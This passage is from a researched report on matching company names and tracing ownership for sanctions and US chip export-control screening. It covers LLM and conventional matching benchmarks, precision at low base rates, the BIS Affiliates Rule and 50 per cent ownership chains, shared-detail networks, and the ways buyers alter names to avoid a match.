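In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested names and addresses separately. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US Treasury's sanctions lists and paired each with an identical copy, a plausible variant, a near miss and an unrelated name or address. That made 2,756 comparisons for each model. GPT-4o wrote the variants and near misses, which Allen and Hatfield reviewed. For "Havin Bank Limited", the variant was "Havin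 Bank Ltd" and the near miss was "Haven Banking Co."

One study compared four large and four small language models with standard ways of comparing spellings, using cut-offs between 80 and 95 out of 100. The strongest conventional method cleaned the text and picked the best of several spelling scores. Compared with that method, the large models cut false positives by 92 per cent and found 11 per cent more true matches. The small models cut false positives by 80 per cent and found as many matches as the large ones.

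These gains are relative. If the conventional method had raised 100 false alerts and found 85 of 100 true matches, the large models would have raised eight false alerts and found about 94 true matches. Simple text cleaning also removed much of the conventional methods' disadvantage. On uncleaned text, the language models found 40 per cent more matches than the average conventional method. A routine with 17 substitutions for names and 37 for addresses, such as "limited" for "ltd", reduced that lead to about 17 per cent.

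The test was easier than a search for Chinese companies in several ways. All the names came from ten Western countries, which Allen and Hatfield chose partly because they could check the languages themselves. They warn that cleaning is less reliable for names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the languages most common on the US lists. In Huyut's Turkish test, comparing spellings found only 69 per cent of Arabic-origin names. Identical strings always counted as a match, so the test never included two different companies with the same name. Near misses counted as non-matches only because GPT-4o wrote them to be non-matches. In a real payment record, "Haven Banking Co." could be a clerk's mistake for "Havin Bank".

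The language models were also much slower, taking about three minutes on average for 400 comparisons, while the conventional methods took about seven milliseconds. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, a language model would take over five days to compare one trade record with a million register entries one at a time.

Allen and Hatfield used a two-stage cascade. A program first gives identical strings a score of 100 and computes the conventional score for the rest, rejecting pairs below 45 and accepting pairs above 98. Only the pairs in between go to a language model. This cut the average running time by 45 per cent, and using the fastest models halved it again. Accuracy barely changed, though they set the limits after looking at results on their own test data. The reduction in running time should be larger in a real search, where far fewer than half the pairs would be close variants or near misses.

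With Chinese names, the first stage of the cascade would decide many of the pairs that most need the second stage, the language model. "Qiulan" and "Aumist", the name the invented company chose for its foreign customers, score about 17 out of 100 when a program compares only the trade names, so the first stage would reject the pair. It would also match two different companies called "Qiulan Technology Co Ltd", because their names are identical.

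### Tests on company records

Results on ordinary company records are generally worse. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* tests the commercial matching program of Revelio, a data company. The researchers added endings such as "Ltd.", "GmbH" or "-Parent" to the names of 995 firms whose identity they knew. The program returned no match for 22.7 per cent of them, although the distinctive part of each name was unchanged. Its precision was 93 per cent and its recall 76 per cent.

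That recall figure appears to leave out firms that the program matched to the wrong company. The program matched about 769 of the 995 firms and got about 715 of those right, so recall across all 995 firms is 72 per cent.

*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) had a better benchmark, because many Swiss company notices carry an official company number. The study used a method designed to avoid false links, which compares the words in names exactly, and checked the groups it formed against these numbers. Precision was 73 per cent, meaning about one link in four was wrong, and recall was 42 per cent.

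*Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025) tested matching methods on legal entities in Portugal. Conventional spelling comparison accepted between 20 and 40 per cent of non-matching pairs. One language model, deBERTa-v3-base, had perfect recall and an F1 score of 95.87 per cent, but it accepted every non-matching pair. Accepting every pair produces that score only if about 92 per cent of the test pairs are true matches, so the score reflects the makeup of the test data rather than the model's ability to distinguish matches from non-matches.

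None of these tests gives a separate score for Chinese companies. Qi and colleagues come closest, but they report one result for all ten places they covered. When a reviewer checked 137 of their pairs, 136 agreed with the labels and one stayed unresolved. For 107 of them, however, the reviewer cited only the Legal Entity Identifier register, which was also the source of the labels. Their system compared names only within one country or territory, so it could not have linked a Hangzhou company to a record that placed it in Hong Kong.

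### Why precision falls outside the benchmark

Precision depends partly on the matching program and partly on how many true matches there are to find. If r is recall, f is the share of non-matching pairs that the program wrongly accepts, and p is the share of all pairs that are true matches, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Smith and colleagues' published figures imply an f of about 3.9 per cent for GPT-4o. In their sample, 0.9 per cent of all pairs were false links and 22.2 per cent were correct rejections, so GPT-4o accepted 0.9 of every 23.1 non-matching pairs.

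Suppose an analyst has a queue of 10,000 candidate pairs and 1 per cent of them are true. GPT-4o would find 99 of the 100 true pairs. It would also wrongly link 3.9 per cent of the other 9,900, or about 386. Only 99 of its 485 links would be right, a precision of about 20 per cent.

| Share of candidate pairs that are true | Precision of the rule matcher | Precision of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 76.9% (the benchmark) | 84% | 99% |
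| 50% (roughly the benchmark's company pairs) | 62% | 96% |
| 10% | 15% | 74% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

The table assumes that r and f are the same in every row, but they would vary somewhat. The benchmark's non-matching pairs were unusually hard because candidate selection had already removed the obvious ones. A queue in which 1 per cent of pairs are true matches would normally contain many easy non-matches. For a precision of 90 per cent in that queue, GPT-4o would have to accept only about 0.11 per cent of the non-matching pairs. It could do so if one non-matching pair in 35 was as hard as the benchmark's and it rejected all the others. Pinyin names would make the queue harder, because the candidates for "Qiulan Technology" would include different companies with exactly that spelling.

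Qi and colleagues tested a real system at about this base rate. After they improved its search component, the system considered 72,660 candidate pairs, of which 679, or 0.9 per cent, were true. It ended with 294 correct links and 14 wrong ones. To keep its precision at 95 per cent, it could accept only about one in 5,000 false pairs, and as a result it missed two-thirds of all the true pairs. Newer and larger models could probably do better, but any system with so few true pairs among its candidates has to reject nearly all the false ones to stay precise.

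Precision also falls as the dataset grows, because false links increase faster than true ones. Suppose every company has exactly two records, and a program finds every true pair but wrongly links one in a million non-matching pairs. A thousand records contain 500 true pairs and about half a million possible pairs, so the program makes half a false link on average, and its precision is 99.9 per cent. A million records contain 500,000 true pairs and about 500 billion possible pairs, so the program makes about 500,000 false links, and its precision is 50 per cent.

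*Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual way of measuring precision can greatly overstate it. In a simulation, the researchers tested an algorithm whose true precision was 52 per cent. They estimated its precision the usual way, by sampling some of the real people in the data and checking only the links among those people's records. The estimates were mostly close to 100 per cent and never below 80, because the false links joined people with similar names and a small sample rarely includes both of them. The problem had come up at PatentsView, a database of American patents, where the data scientists who maintain it saw lower accuracy in practice than the near-perfect benchmark scores implied.

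*How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) warns that ranking programs by their F1 scores on benchmark data can put them in the wrong order for performance on larger populations.

Binette and colleagues also proposed a cheaper and fairer check. A tester picks records at random from the whole dataset and examines everything the program has linked to each one. Two reviewers did this for 100 inventors, removing patents that did not belong and searching for missing ones. Inventors with many patents were more likely to be picked, so the estimate corrects for this. Because the reviewers started from the program's answer, they probably overlooked some errors, and Binette and colleagues say the results may be slightly optimistic. An investigator could do the same with 100 importers chosen at random from a linked trade database.

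### Live screening systems

Banks run matching software against sanctions lists every day, and regulators have tested some of these systems. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers work with more than 150 firms. When a test name matched the sanctions list exactly, 90 per cent of the alerts identified the right party. When the name had small changes, such as minor spelling variations, 75 per cent did. The FCA does not say how many test names produced no alert.

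Some failures had little to do with spelling. Some systems skipped one-word names or names containing digits by default, and others failed on very long names without raising an alert. Chinese company names would trigger all of these failures, because some are one word, like "Qiulan", some contain numbers, and a full name in pinyin without spaces is one very long word. The FCA also found systems that were poor at detecting names in other alphabets. Several firms had to ask their software vendor why a name had not matched.

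True matches are also rare in the FCA's data. Among firms that repeatedly screened their customers, 95 per cent had found no true matches among those customers since 2022. Unless those firms missed some, all their customer alerts in that period were false. A company screening its buyers against the Entity List is probably in a similar position, so most of its alerts will be false even if its software is good.

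### Judging a vendor's claims

Companies that sell matching software to exporters and governments publish few verifiable figures. Sayari's *End-use evasion is harder to hide now* says its entity resolution cut manual review time by 70 per cent, covers more than 250 jurisdictions and answers queries in under two seconds on average. It also says 78 per cent of BIS enforcement actions in 2024 involved shell companies in third countries, citing the bureau's annual report and Sayari's own research. Sayari's product page gives no precision or recall figures.

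None of these claims shows how often Sayari's links are right. A large drop in review time could mean that the software raises fewer false alerts, or fewer alerts of any sort. Coverage of 500 million companies is useful, but a larger database also contains more companies with similar names. The 78 per cent figure is about how smugglers work, and would be the same if the software found none of them.

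An independent test of a product may not predict its error rate for a particular buyer either. AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* quotes Gibraltar's gambling regulator as finding that the same technology gave "materially different results" depending on how firms configured it. AML Analytics sells such tests, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the FCA independently criticised firms for keeping old vendor settings without reassessing them.

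The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, has published the most practical guidance. Its *Feedback from Thematic Reviews of AIs’ Sanctions Screening Systems* (2018), where "AIs" means authorised institutions such as banks, reports that a few banks could not explain their settings and relied too heavily on their vendors. HKMA expects banks to test a system before using it and to keep testing it, and said that testing once a year or less was not enough. McGlynn's *Seminar on Thematic Review of AIs’ Sanctions Screening Systems* (2018) describes how the regulator tested banks itself by entering sanctioned names, first unchanged and then slightly altered, and by checking whether staff could cope with the number of false alerts. HKMA's *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026) adds that the testers should be independent experts and that the logic of any AI in the system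 should be explainable.

For someone buying a tool to look for chip diversion, this guidance and the published tests suggest asking to see:

- The raw counts of true links, false links and missed links, with the share of test pairs that were true. A precision figure without that share can't be carried over to the buyer's own data.
- Results on Chinese companies, separately for pinyin, translated, Cantonese-based and self-chosen English names. An average over all names could hide a complete failure on one of these.
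- How many true pairs candidate selection lost. A recall figure for the scoring step alone leaves these out.
- Results on sister companies and on unrelated companies with the same pinyin spelling, since these are the false links most likely to put the wrong firm under suspicion.
- Which names the system skips or shortens, what its current threshold is, and who chose it.
- The documents behind any given link, so that an analyst can check it without relying on the score.

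The buyer can also run a trial. It could take 200 mainland companies whose social credit codes it knows, write each name in its various Latin forms, mix these into ordinary records and count how many the tool finds. To measure precision, it should check a reasonably large random sample of the tool's links. If a sample of 50 links contains no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 300 error-free links, the upper limit is about 1 per cent.

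Tools such as Sayari's also report owners, shared directors and trading partners. Anyone buying such a tool needs separate error rates for those links, because a program can identify two companies correctly and still be wrong about whether one owns the other.

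## Tracing ownership when the names share nothing

A company that buys another often does not change the acquired company's name, and a company that sets up a subsidiary can call it anything. The American aerospace group HEICO owns a firm called Blue Aerospace, but an analyst could not discover this by comparing the two names. Comparing names would also fail to link Qiulan Computing and Bukit Lampu Systems in the invented example, so the analyst has to find a document that records the shareholding.

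Better matching software doesn't remove the need to trace ownership. Two records of one company tend to resemble each other, but a parent and its subsidiary are different companies, registered separately and often in different countries. The evidence that one owns the other may not appear in either company's own record.

### Testing name matching on corporate families

Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured how much corporate ownership can be found by matching names, using 6,638,350 rows of US federal contract awards for the 2025 fiscal year. Suppliers name their ultimate parent when they register with the government, and a false statement can have legal consequences. Gupta could therefore check name matching against declared ownership.

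Of the companies that filled in the parent field, 86.3 per cent named themselves. That is the correct entry for a company with no parent, but counting those entries as family links would have made the test far too easy. Gupta removed them, along with some families that looked mistaken, which left 13,716 true pairs of subsidiary and parent. Adding three false pairs for each true one brought the total to 54,864 pairs, covering 10,307 families.

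Gupta then sorted the pairs by how similar the names were. In 55 per cent of the true pairs, the two names were identical, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. In 21.5 per cent, the names differed but shared a distinctive word, not counting words like "Holdings" and "International". The remaining 23.5 per cent, or 3,222 pairs, shared no distinctive word. The table shows the share of true pairs that each method found in the data Gupta held out for testing.

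| Method | Identical names | Shared distinctive word | No shared distinctive word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison after cleaning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Overlap of distinctive words | 99.2% | 43.5% | 0% |
| Similarity of the whole string | 100% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Shared three-letter sequences, with rare ones counting more | 100% | 49.9% | 4.2% |
| Embeddings from a small language model | 100% | 64.3% | 4.7% |

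The method using three-letter sequences was the best of the four that compare spelling. It found 67.3 per cent of all true pairs, but most of those had identical names. The embeddings did better than this method when the names shared a word, but barely better when they didn't.

These figures are for pairs that Gupta gave each method. In a real search, candidate selection must first propose the pairs to compare. Gupta tried seven ways of doing this on 114,230 entities, which make about 6.5 billion possible pairs. Two look for shared distinctive words, so they cannot find pairs that share none. The others use four-letter fragments, alphabetical neighbours, similar sounds, shared postal codes or cities, and embeddings. Embeddings did best on the pairs with no shared distinctive word, proposing 2.9 per cent of them.

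Together, the seven methods proposed 6.8 per cent of the parent-subsidiary pairs whose names share nothing. They generated 13 million candidate pairs, 8.5 times as many as the ordinary shared-word method. At that rate, about 932 of every 1,000 such subsidiaries would never reach the matcher, however good it was.

Addresses and telephone numbers hardly help either, because many parents are holding companies that never trade. Only 608 of the 10,307 parents, or 5.9 per cent, had received a federal award themselves, and the data had no address for the others. Only 130 true pairs had no shared word in their names and an address for both companies, and 10 per cent of those had the same address.

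Gupta tested fairly simple methods and did not try a large language model. Such a model might well identify HEICO as the owner of Blue Aerospace, since company filings are on the web and probably in its training data. But that works only for published ownership, and nobody will have published who owns a Malaysian company that a broker set up last month.

The suppliers in this test also declared their parents, and most had no reason to avoid the corporate family's name. A front company has a reason to avoid its real owner's name, so nearly all of its links to that owner should fall in the last column of the table. Looking up the owner is the obvious remedy for a declared subsidiary, but it also fails if the owner never put its name on a filing.

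### How far to trust a declared parent

The pairs with unrelated names could be mistakes in the government's data, so Gupta checked them against Exhibit 21, the list of subsidiaries that American listed companies attach to their annual reports. The parent's lawyers prepare that list under securities law, separately from what a subsidiary enters when it registers as a supplier.

Gupta checked 1,575 declared links against 160 Exhibit 21 subsidiary lists and found 77.7 per cent of them there. Of the 794 links between names with no word in common, 510 (64.2 per cent) appeared. To see how many of these matches could be accidental, Gupta repeated the search using the lists of other, randomly chosen parents and confirmed only 0.16 per cent. Other documents from the right parent confirmed one link in 244, and lists of about the same length from wrong parents confirmed 5.8 per cent. The links between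 unrelated names are therefore mostly genuine. The unconfirmed third may still be correct, since companies may leave minor subsidiaries off Exhibit 21 and Gupta's program could not read every list completely.

Checking the right document thus confirmed nearly two-thirds of the links, while name matching missed almost all of them. The comparison is rough because the sample came from the largest families and covered only parents that file with American securities regulators, which excludes private Chinese groups because they don't file an Exhibit 21.

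The government publishes the same supplier registrations through a lookup service and in a bulk archive, but the two often disagree about parent companies. For 248 entities that had a separate parent in both, the parents' names agreed in 73.8 per cent of cases, and in 18.5 per cent the two sources listed substantively different companies. Another 264 entities had a parent in one source and none in the other. Some of the companies had changed hands between the two snapshots, some had not updated their registration after a takeover, and some entries were plainly wrong. For example, the archive lists a removals firm as the parent of 103 waste-management entities.

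Gupta tried to catch such errors automatically by flagging families whose members had names unlike the parent's. The rule flagged the removals firm, but also Arctic Slope Regional Corporation, which does own its differently named subsidiaries. Since a conglomerate and a data error can't be told apart by name, Gupta checked 28 large families by hand and removed eight. Removing them did not cause the poor results for unrelated names, because with them included the best recall was even lower, at 0.9 per cent.

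An ownership link in a database should include a date and a source. An analyst who finds that a parent company sold Bukit Lampu in March needs to know whether the suspicious shipment was in February or April.

### When ownership triggers a licence requirement

Until September 2025, putting a company on the Entity List restricted sales to that company and its branches, but not to its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS could add one to the list.

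On 29 September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed parties together, directly or through other companies. The US Treasury had long applied the same threshold to its own sanctions list.

Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter is liable for an unlicensed sale even if it did not know who owned the buyer, although its knowledge affects the penalty. If it knows that a listed company has a stake in the buyer but can't find out how large, it must resolve the question, find an applicable exception or obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) points out that the government's combined screening list is no longer complete, since it does not include the affiliates that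 the rule covers.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after it had been in force for six weeks. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then the older standard applies. Exporters should still look for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

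### A chain of 50 per cent stakes

Suppose that Qiulan, which is on the Entity List, owns 50 per cent of an invented Hong Kong company, Harbour Crest Holdings. Harbour Crest owns 50 per cent of Tanah Biru Capital in Singapore, and Tanah Biru owns 50 per cent of Bukit Lampu in Malaysia. No other listed party holds shares in any of them.

Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter applies the 50 per cent test separately at each level, and a company that meets it counts as restricted when the exporter tests the company below. Harbour Crest is restricted because Qiulan owns half of it, Tanah Biru because Harbour Crest owns half of it, and Bukit Lampu because Tanah Biru owns half of it. Bukit Lampu is restricted even though Qiulan's economic interest in it, found by multiplying the stakes, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent.

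Now suppose that Qiulan's stake in Harbour Crest is 49 per cent and the other two stakes stay at 50.

| Company | Qiulan's economic interest with 50% at the top | Restricted? | Qiulan's economic interest with 49% at the top | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Crest | 50% | Yes | 49% | No |
| Tanah Biru | 25% | Yes | 24.5% | No |
| Bukit Lampu | 12.5% | Yes | 12.25% | No |

A change of one percentage point at the top of the chain removes the automatic restriction from all three companies, but lowers Qiulan's interest in Bukit Lampu by only a quarter of a point. If the 49 per cent stake were at the bottom instead, only Bukit Lampu would be unrestricted. The results can also seem backwards. If Qiulan owned 49 per cent of Harbour Crest, and each lower company belonged entirely to the one above it, Qiulan would have a 49 per cent interest in Bukit Lampu and the restriction would not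 apply, even though it applies to the 12.5 per cent interest in the first chain.

A sharp threshold like this gives listed companies an incentive to keep their stake in another company at 49 per cent. BIS therefore treats a significant minority stake held by a listed company, or board members shared with one, as a warning sign that calls for further checks. It can also add a company below the threshold to the Entity List by name.

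Small shareholders matter too because stakes are added together. In an example from BIS, one listed company owns 35 per cent of Company C and another owns 15 per cent, so C is restricted, and so is Company D, which C half owns. An analyst who missed the holder of the 15 per cent would clear both. A restricted company is also subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners, however small that owner's share. In an example from Morrison Foerster, one listed firm owns 45 per cent of a company and another, which is subject to wider controls on foreign-made goods, owns 5 per cent, so those controls apply to the company too.

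Misidentifying an owner can change which companies appear restricted, just as miscalculating its share can. Suppose Harbour Crest's Hong Kong filing names its half-owner in Latin letters as "Qiulan Technology". If the analyst assumes this is the listed Hangzhou firm, but it is another company with the same pinyin name, three companies wrongly appear restricted. If the filing instead says "Aumist" and the analyst doesn't know that this is Qiulan's chosen English name, all three wrongly appear unrestricted. The same mistake about Tanah Biru's shareholding in Bukit Lampu would affect only Bukit Lampu, so it makes sense to check the top of an ownership chain first.

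The conclusion that Bukit Lampu is restricted depends on four findings: the identity of Qiulan and the three shareholdings. If each is 95 per cent likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. If the errors tend to occur together, for instance because all the findings come from one outdated database, the chance is higher, up to a maximum of 95 per cent. The minimum is 80 per cent, which would apply if no two errors ever coincided. For an analyst to be 95 per cent sure of the whole chain, each finding would need to be about 98.7 per cent certain if the findings are independent.

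A second chain of evidence for the same conclusion helps most if it draws on different documents. If two independent chains each have an 81 per cent chance of being right, there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them is right. The gain is much smaller if both rely on the same filing to identify Qiulan.

### Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters

BIS has not suspended a separate ownership test for advanced chips. The test requires a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to 17 November 2023.

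If Qiulan owned all of Harbour Crest, Tanah Biru and Bukit Lampu, the exporter would therefore need a licence to send Bukit Lampu restricted GPUs even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The suspension matters more for goods not controlled as advanced chips. It also matters when a listed company has a large stake in a buyer but is not the company at the top. In the chain of 50 per cent stakes, each company could have a second owner with an equal share. That owner makes no difference under the Affiliates Rule, but the headquarters test depends on which of the two counts as the parent.

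BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, applied the headquarters test to data centres' customers. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there.

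The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 690 to 860 H200-class chips. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several of them. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Ownership research used to cover only the company that bought the chips. An exporter selling to Bukit Lampu now also has to ask who owns Bukit Lampu's customers, which may be small firms with no public shareholder lists. BIS expects exporters and data centres to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the countries concerned. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, the data-centre control depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to know, so an exporter would find it hard to claim ignorance if the customer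 list were full of newly founded companies.

The same rule's new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files certain reports. A false link usually adds a licence requirement, but here it can remove one. An exporter that wrongly links Bukit Lampu to an American company with a similar name could wrongly treat Bukit Lampu as exempt. Exporters should therefore demand evidence of ownership from the American parent itself, such as a subsidiary list or a letter from an address the exporter found independently.

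A company can be registered in one country and headquartered in another. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. Similarly, a Delaware company run from an office in Shenzhen does not count as an American parent under the exemption. An analyst who only traces shareholdings to the last register may identify the right company but assign it to the wrong country.

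Shareholdings also don't always show who controls a company. Several Chinese internet groups control their operating companies in China through contracts, while founders or employees hold the shares. A program that adds up ownership percentages would place such an operating company outside the group. The word "control" in BIS's instruction to exporters covers more than share ownership.

### Networks built from shared details

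A chain of shareholdings often ends at a private person who may be holding the shares for somebody else. Investigators then look for indirect signs that companies belong together, such as shared directors, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and secretarial firms. They usually map these as a network, where each company, person, address or telephone number is a point and lines join each company to its details. Starting from Bukit Lampu, an analyst might find that its director also runs a firm in Johor, and that the Johor firm has the same telephone number as a company already caught shipping GPUs.

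Such lines do not establish ownership, and American law treats the two differently. As noted above, BIS regards a shared board member as a reason to investigate. One person can matter more under Treasury sanctions, because OFAC, the office that runs them, warns Americans not to enter into a contract signed by a sanctioned individual, even if that person signed for a company that is not itself sanctioned.

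The more companies share a detail, the weaker it is as evidence of common ownership. Companies in Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia must have a registered office and a company secretary, and small ones commonly pay a secretarial firm to provide both. Suppose Bukit Lampu has five sister companies, all at its address. If seven companies use that address, five of the other six are sisters, and a shared address is good evidence. If the address belongs to a secretarial firm with 2,000 clients there, only five of the other 1,999 are sisters, or 0.25 per cent. A program that linked every pair of clients would create 1,999,000 links.

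The secretarial firm may also supply the address, the telephone number, the secretary and a director who sits on hundreds of other boards. Two of its clients would then match on all four fields because they bought the same package, and adding a match weight for each field would count that one fact four times.

Matching companies by address also misses real relationships. In Gupta's data, at most 10 per cent of true pairs in any of the three groups shared an address, even when both companies had one on record.

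Before drafting the Affiliates Rule, BIS had put certain addresses on the Entity List because secretarial or logistics firms there were associated with a great deal of diversion. Those listings restrict companies operating at the addresses, but the Affiliates Rule does not extend the restrictions to a subsidiary elsewhere if the parent's use of a listed address is the only concern about the parent. BIS explained that a parent merely registered at a secretarial firm's office may not pose the same risk.

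### How one false link merges two groups

The simplest way to form groups is to put two companies together if any path of lines connects them, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C are in the same group. This is reasonable when each line means "same company", because A and C must then be the same company too, but far less reasonable when the lines mean "shares an address".

Suppose a network contains two correctly assembled groups, one of 40 companies and one of 25. A program then mistakes a director named Wang Lei in the first group for a different Wang Lei in the second, and merges the groups into one of 65. The original groups contained 780 and 300 true pairs of companies, or 1,080 in all. The merger adds 40 × 25, or 1,000, false pairs, so one wrong link reduces precision from 100 to 52 per cent. If one of the 25 is on the Entity List, all 40 companies in the other group appear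 to be connected to a listed firm.

Larger groups are more likely to pick up a false link. If each company has a 1 per cent chance of a false link to some outside company, a group of 40 has a 33 per cent chance of at least one, and a group of 200 has an 87 per cent chance. Every merger makes the group larger and the next merger more likely. Without correction, such a program tends to combine guilty companies, innocent companies and several secretarial firms into one very large group.

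Gupta also tried to reconstruct whole families from the procurement data, using 902 families with at least two subsidiaries. A method that considered only pairs of names with a distinctive word in common reproduced 16.6 per cent of the families in the test set exactly. Considering every possible pair raised its F1 score on pairs from 32.2 to 39.4, but the share of families it got exactly right fell to 14.9 per cent, because some of the extra links joined separate families. The test set had only 181 families, so the fall could be chance. The result still shows that a better score on pairs need not produce better groups, which matters because investigators publish or act on groups.

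### Limiting the damage

The most useful precaution is to distinguish three kinds of link between records, because many false claims of ownership come from software that draws them all the same way. A "same company" link merges two records. A shareholding link runs from owner to subsidiary, with a percentage and a date, and only these links should enter the 50 per cent calculation. A shared address or telephone number is a clue to where an analyst might find a shareholding.

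Analysts can also make the program ignore any detail shared by more than, say, 20 companies. This removes the secretarial firm's 1,999,000 lines, but it would also remove the lines between 60 subsidiaries that a genuine group runs from its own head office. When many companies share an address, analysts should therefore find out what the address is before discarding it.

Contradictions should prevent merging two records, no matter how high their match score is. Two records with different current numbers in the same register belong to different companies, and two directors with different full identity numbers are different people. Dates can also rule out a connection. A director who left one firm in 2019 and joined another in 2024 does not link them the way serving on both boards at once would.

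Some methods add a record to a group only if it resembles most of the existing members. In the Wang Lei example, only one of the 1,000 possible pairs between the two groups is linked, so such a method would not merge them. This works well for deciding which records name the same company, since all of those should look alike, but badly for corporate families, where two subsidiaries may have nothing in common except a parent.

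For families, a better method is to look for bridges, the lines whose removal would split a group in two. A program can quickly list every bridge in a large network and rank them by how many pairs each one connects. The Wang Lei line would rank near the top with 1,000 pairs, and checking the two men's identity numbers would undo the whole merger. The program should not delete bridges by itself, because every shareholding in the chain from Qiulan to Bukit Lampu is a bridge, and deleting any of them would hide the owner.

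Longer paths are also less reliable. If each line is 95 per cent certain and independent of the others, a path of 14 lines is more likely than not to contain an error, and a network tool can easily return one that long. An analyst who receives the path with the document behind each line can see whether Bukit Lampu is connected to Qiulan through three shareholdings or through two rented offices and a common surname. A tool that reports only "connected to an Entity List company" gives the same result in both cases.

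## Names and companies chosen to avoid a match

Most companies in matching benchmarks want their customers to recognise them, but a buyer trying to avoid a match with the Entity List does not. It controls many of the fields that a matching program compares, including its English name, telephone number and address, and it can set up a new company cheaply. Error rates measured on ordinary records therefore understate how often matching programs miss the buyers that investigators most want to find.

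### Accidental and deliberate differences

In February 2023 Bank of Scotland processed 24 payments on the account of a person under British sanctions, which led to a £160,000 penalty. Comsure, a compliance consultancy, traces the failure to the customer's UK passport, which spelled the name with altered characters and an extra character and left out the middle name. These differences are common when people write Russian names in English. A separate alert went off the next day because the customer was politically prominent, but human error kept it from going further.

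A screening program scores such a spelling the same way whether a clerk or the customer chose it. Clerks produce many kinds of variation, most of them easy to match, but an evader can choose the kind that programs handle worst.

As a rough guide, comparing spellings in Huyut's Turkish test found 93.1 per cent of the listed people when the six kinds of name were equally common. The same program would have found about 69 per cent if all of those people had used Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names.

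Weights learned from honest companies also make the program underestimate the probability of a match when a company is trying to avoid one. In the invented search of a million companies, records of the same company agreed on the trade name 90 per cent of the time, so a different trade name cut the odds of a match to a tenth. Suppose Qiulan starts calling itself "Aumist" on its orders, but the city, industry word and telephone number still agree with its register entry. The program would give a match a probability of about 8 per cent. If companies avoiding a match kept their trade name only 5 per cent of the time, a different name would barely lower the odds, and the same evidence would give about 46 per cent.

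Benchmarks can't easily correct for this, because they contain only pairs somebody has already recognised. GPT-4o found 99.1 per cent of the true pairs in the test by Smith and colleagues. If a quarter of the true pairs in a chip investigation had names with nothing in common, and GPT-4o found none of those but did as well on the rest as in the test, it would find about 74 per cent overall.

### What each kind of evasion does to matching

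The table runs from the kind of evasion that does least damage to matching to the kind that does most.

| What the buyer changes | Effect on matching | What still gives it away | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling of its name | Lowers the score | The rest of the name, the address, the telephone number | Seconds of computing, plus more false alerts |
| English name | Name comparison fails | Registration number or Chinese name | Minutes, if the seller has the business licence |
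| Registered name or address | Old Chinese and Latin names both fail | Registration number, the register's history of changes | Access to the mainland register |
| Its name, to one like a reputable firm's | Links it to the wrong company's clean record | Registration number, founding date, contact details found independently | A lookup or a telephone call for each buyer |
| The company itself, run by the same people | No match exists to find | Directors, managers, premises, customers | Hours or days of research |
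| The owner on paper | Ownership records lead to the wrong person | Payments, instructions, movement of the goods | Usually a bank's records or a court order |

A company that misspells, translates or changes its name is still the same legal entity, so a better search can find the match. A successor is a different legal entity, so a program is correct not to match it with its predecessor. To connect the two, an investigator has to find out who runs the new company and for whom.

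### Regulators' tests of altered spelling

Nearly all the measurements concern altered spelling, because financial regulators test banks on it. Guernsey's regulator tested 21 firms, mostly banks, with 10,100 names (Herquin, Smith and Hodgson, 2022, *2021 Thematic Review*). Half of the 10,000 listed names appeared exactly as listed, and the other half had a single change, such as a missing letter, a replaced letter or a missing word. The other 100 names were on no list, and were included partly to detect cheating.

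South Africa's central bank had 30 firms tested in 2014 and held a follow-up review in 2017. The results come from AML Analytics (2025), which sells such tests. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) gives a third set of figures, global benchmarks from July 2020.

| Test | Exact names | Altered names |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2014 | 83% | 70% |
| South Africa, 2017 | 93% | 89% |
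| Guernsey, customer screening | 96% | 84% |
| Guernsey, payment screening | 97% | 94% |
| Global benchmark, customer screening | 97% | 91% |
| Global benchmark, payment screening | 96% | 92% |

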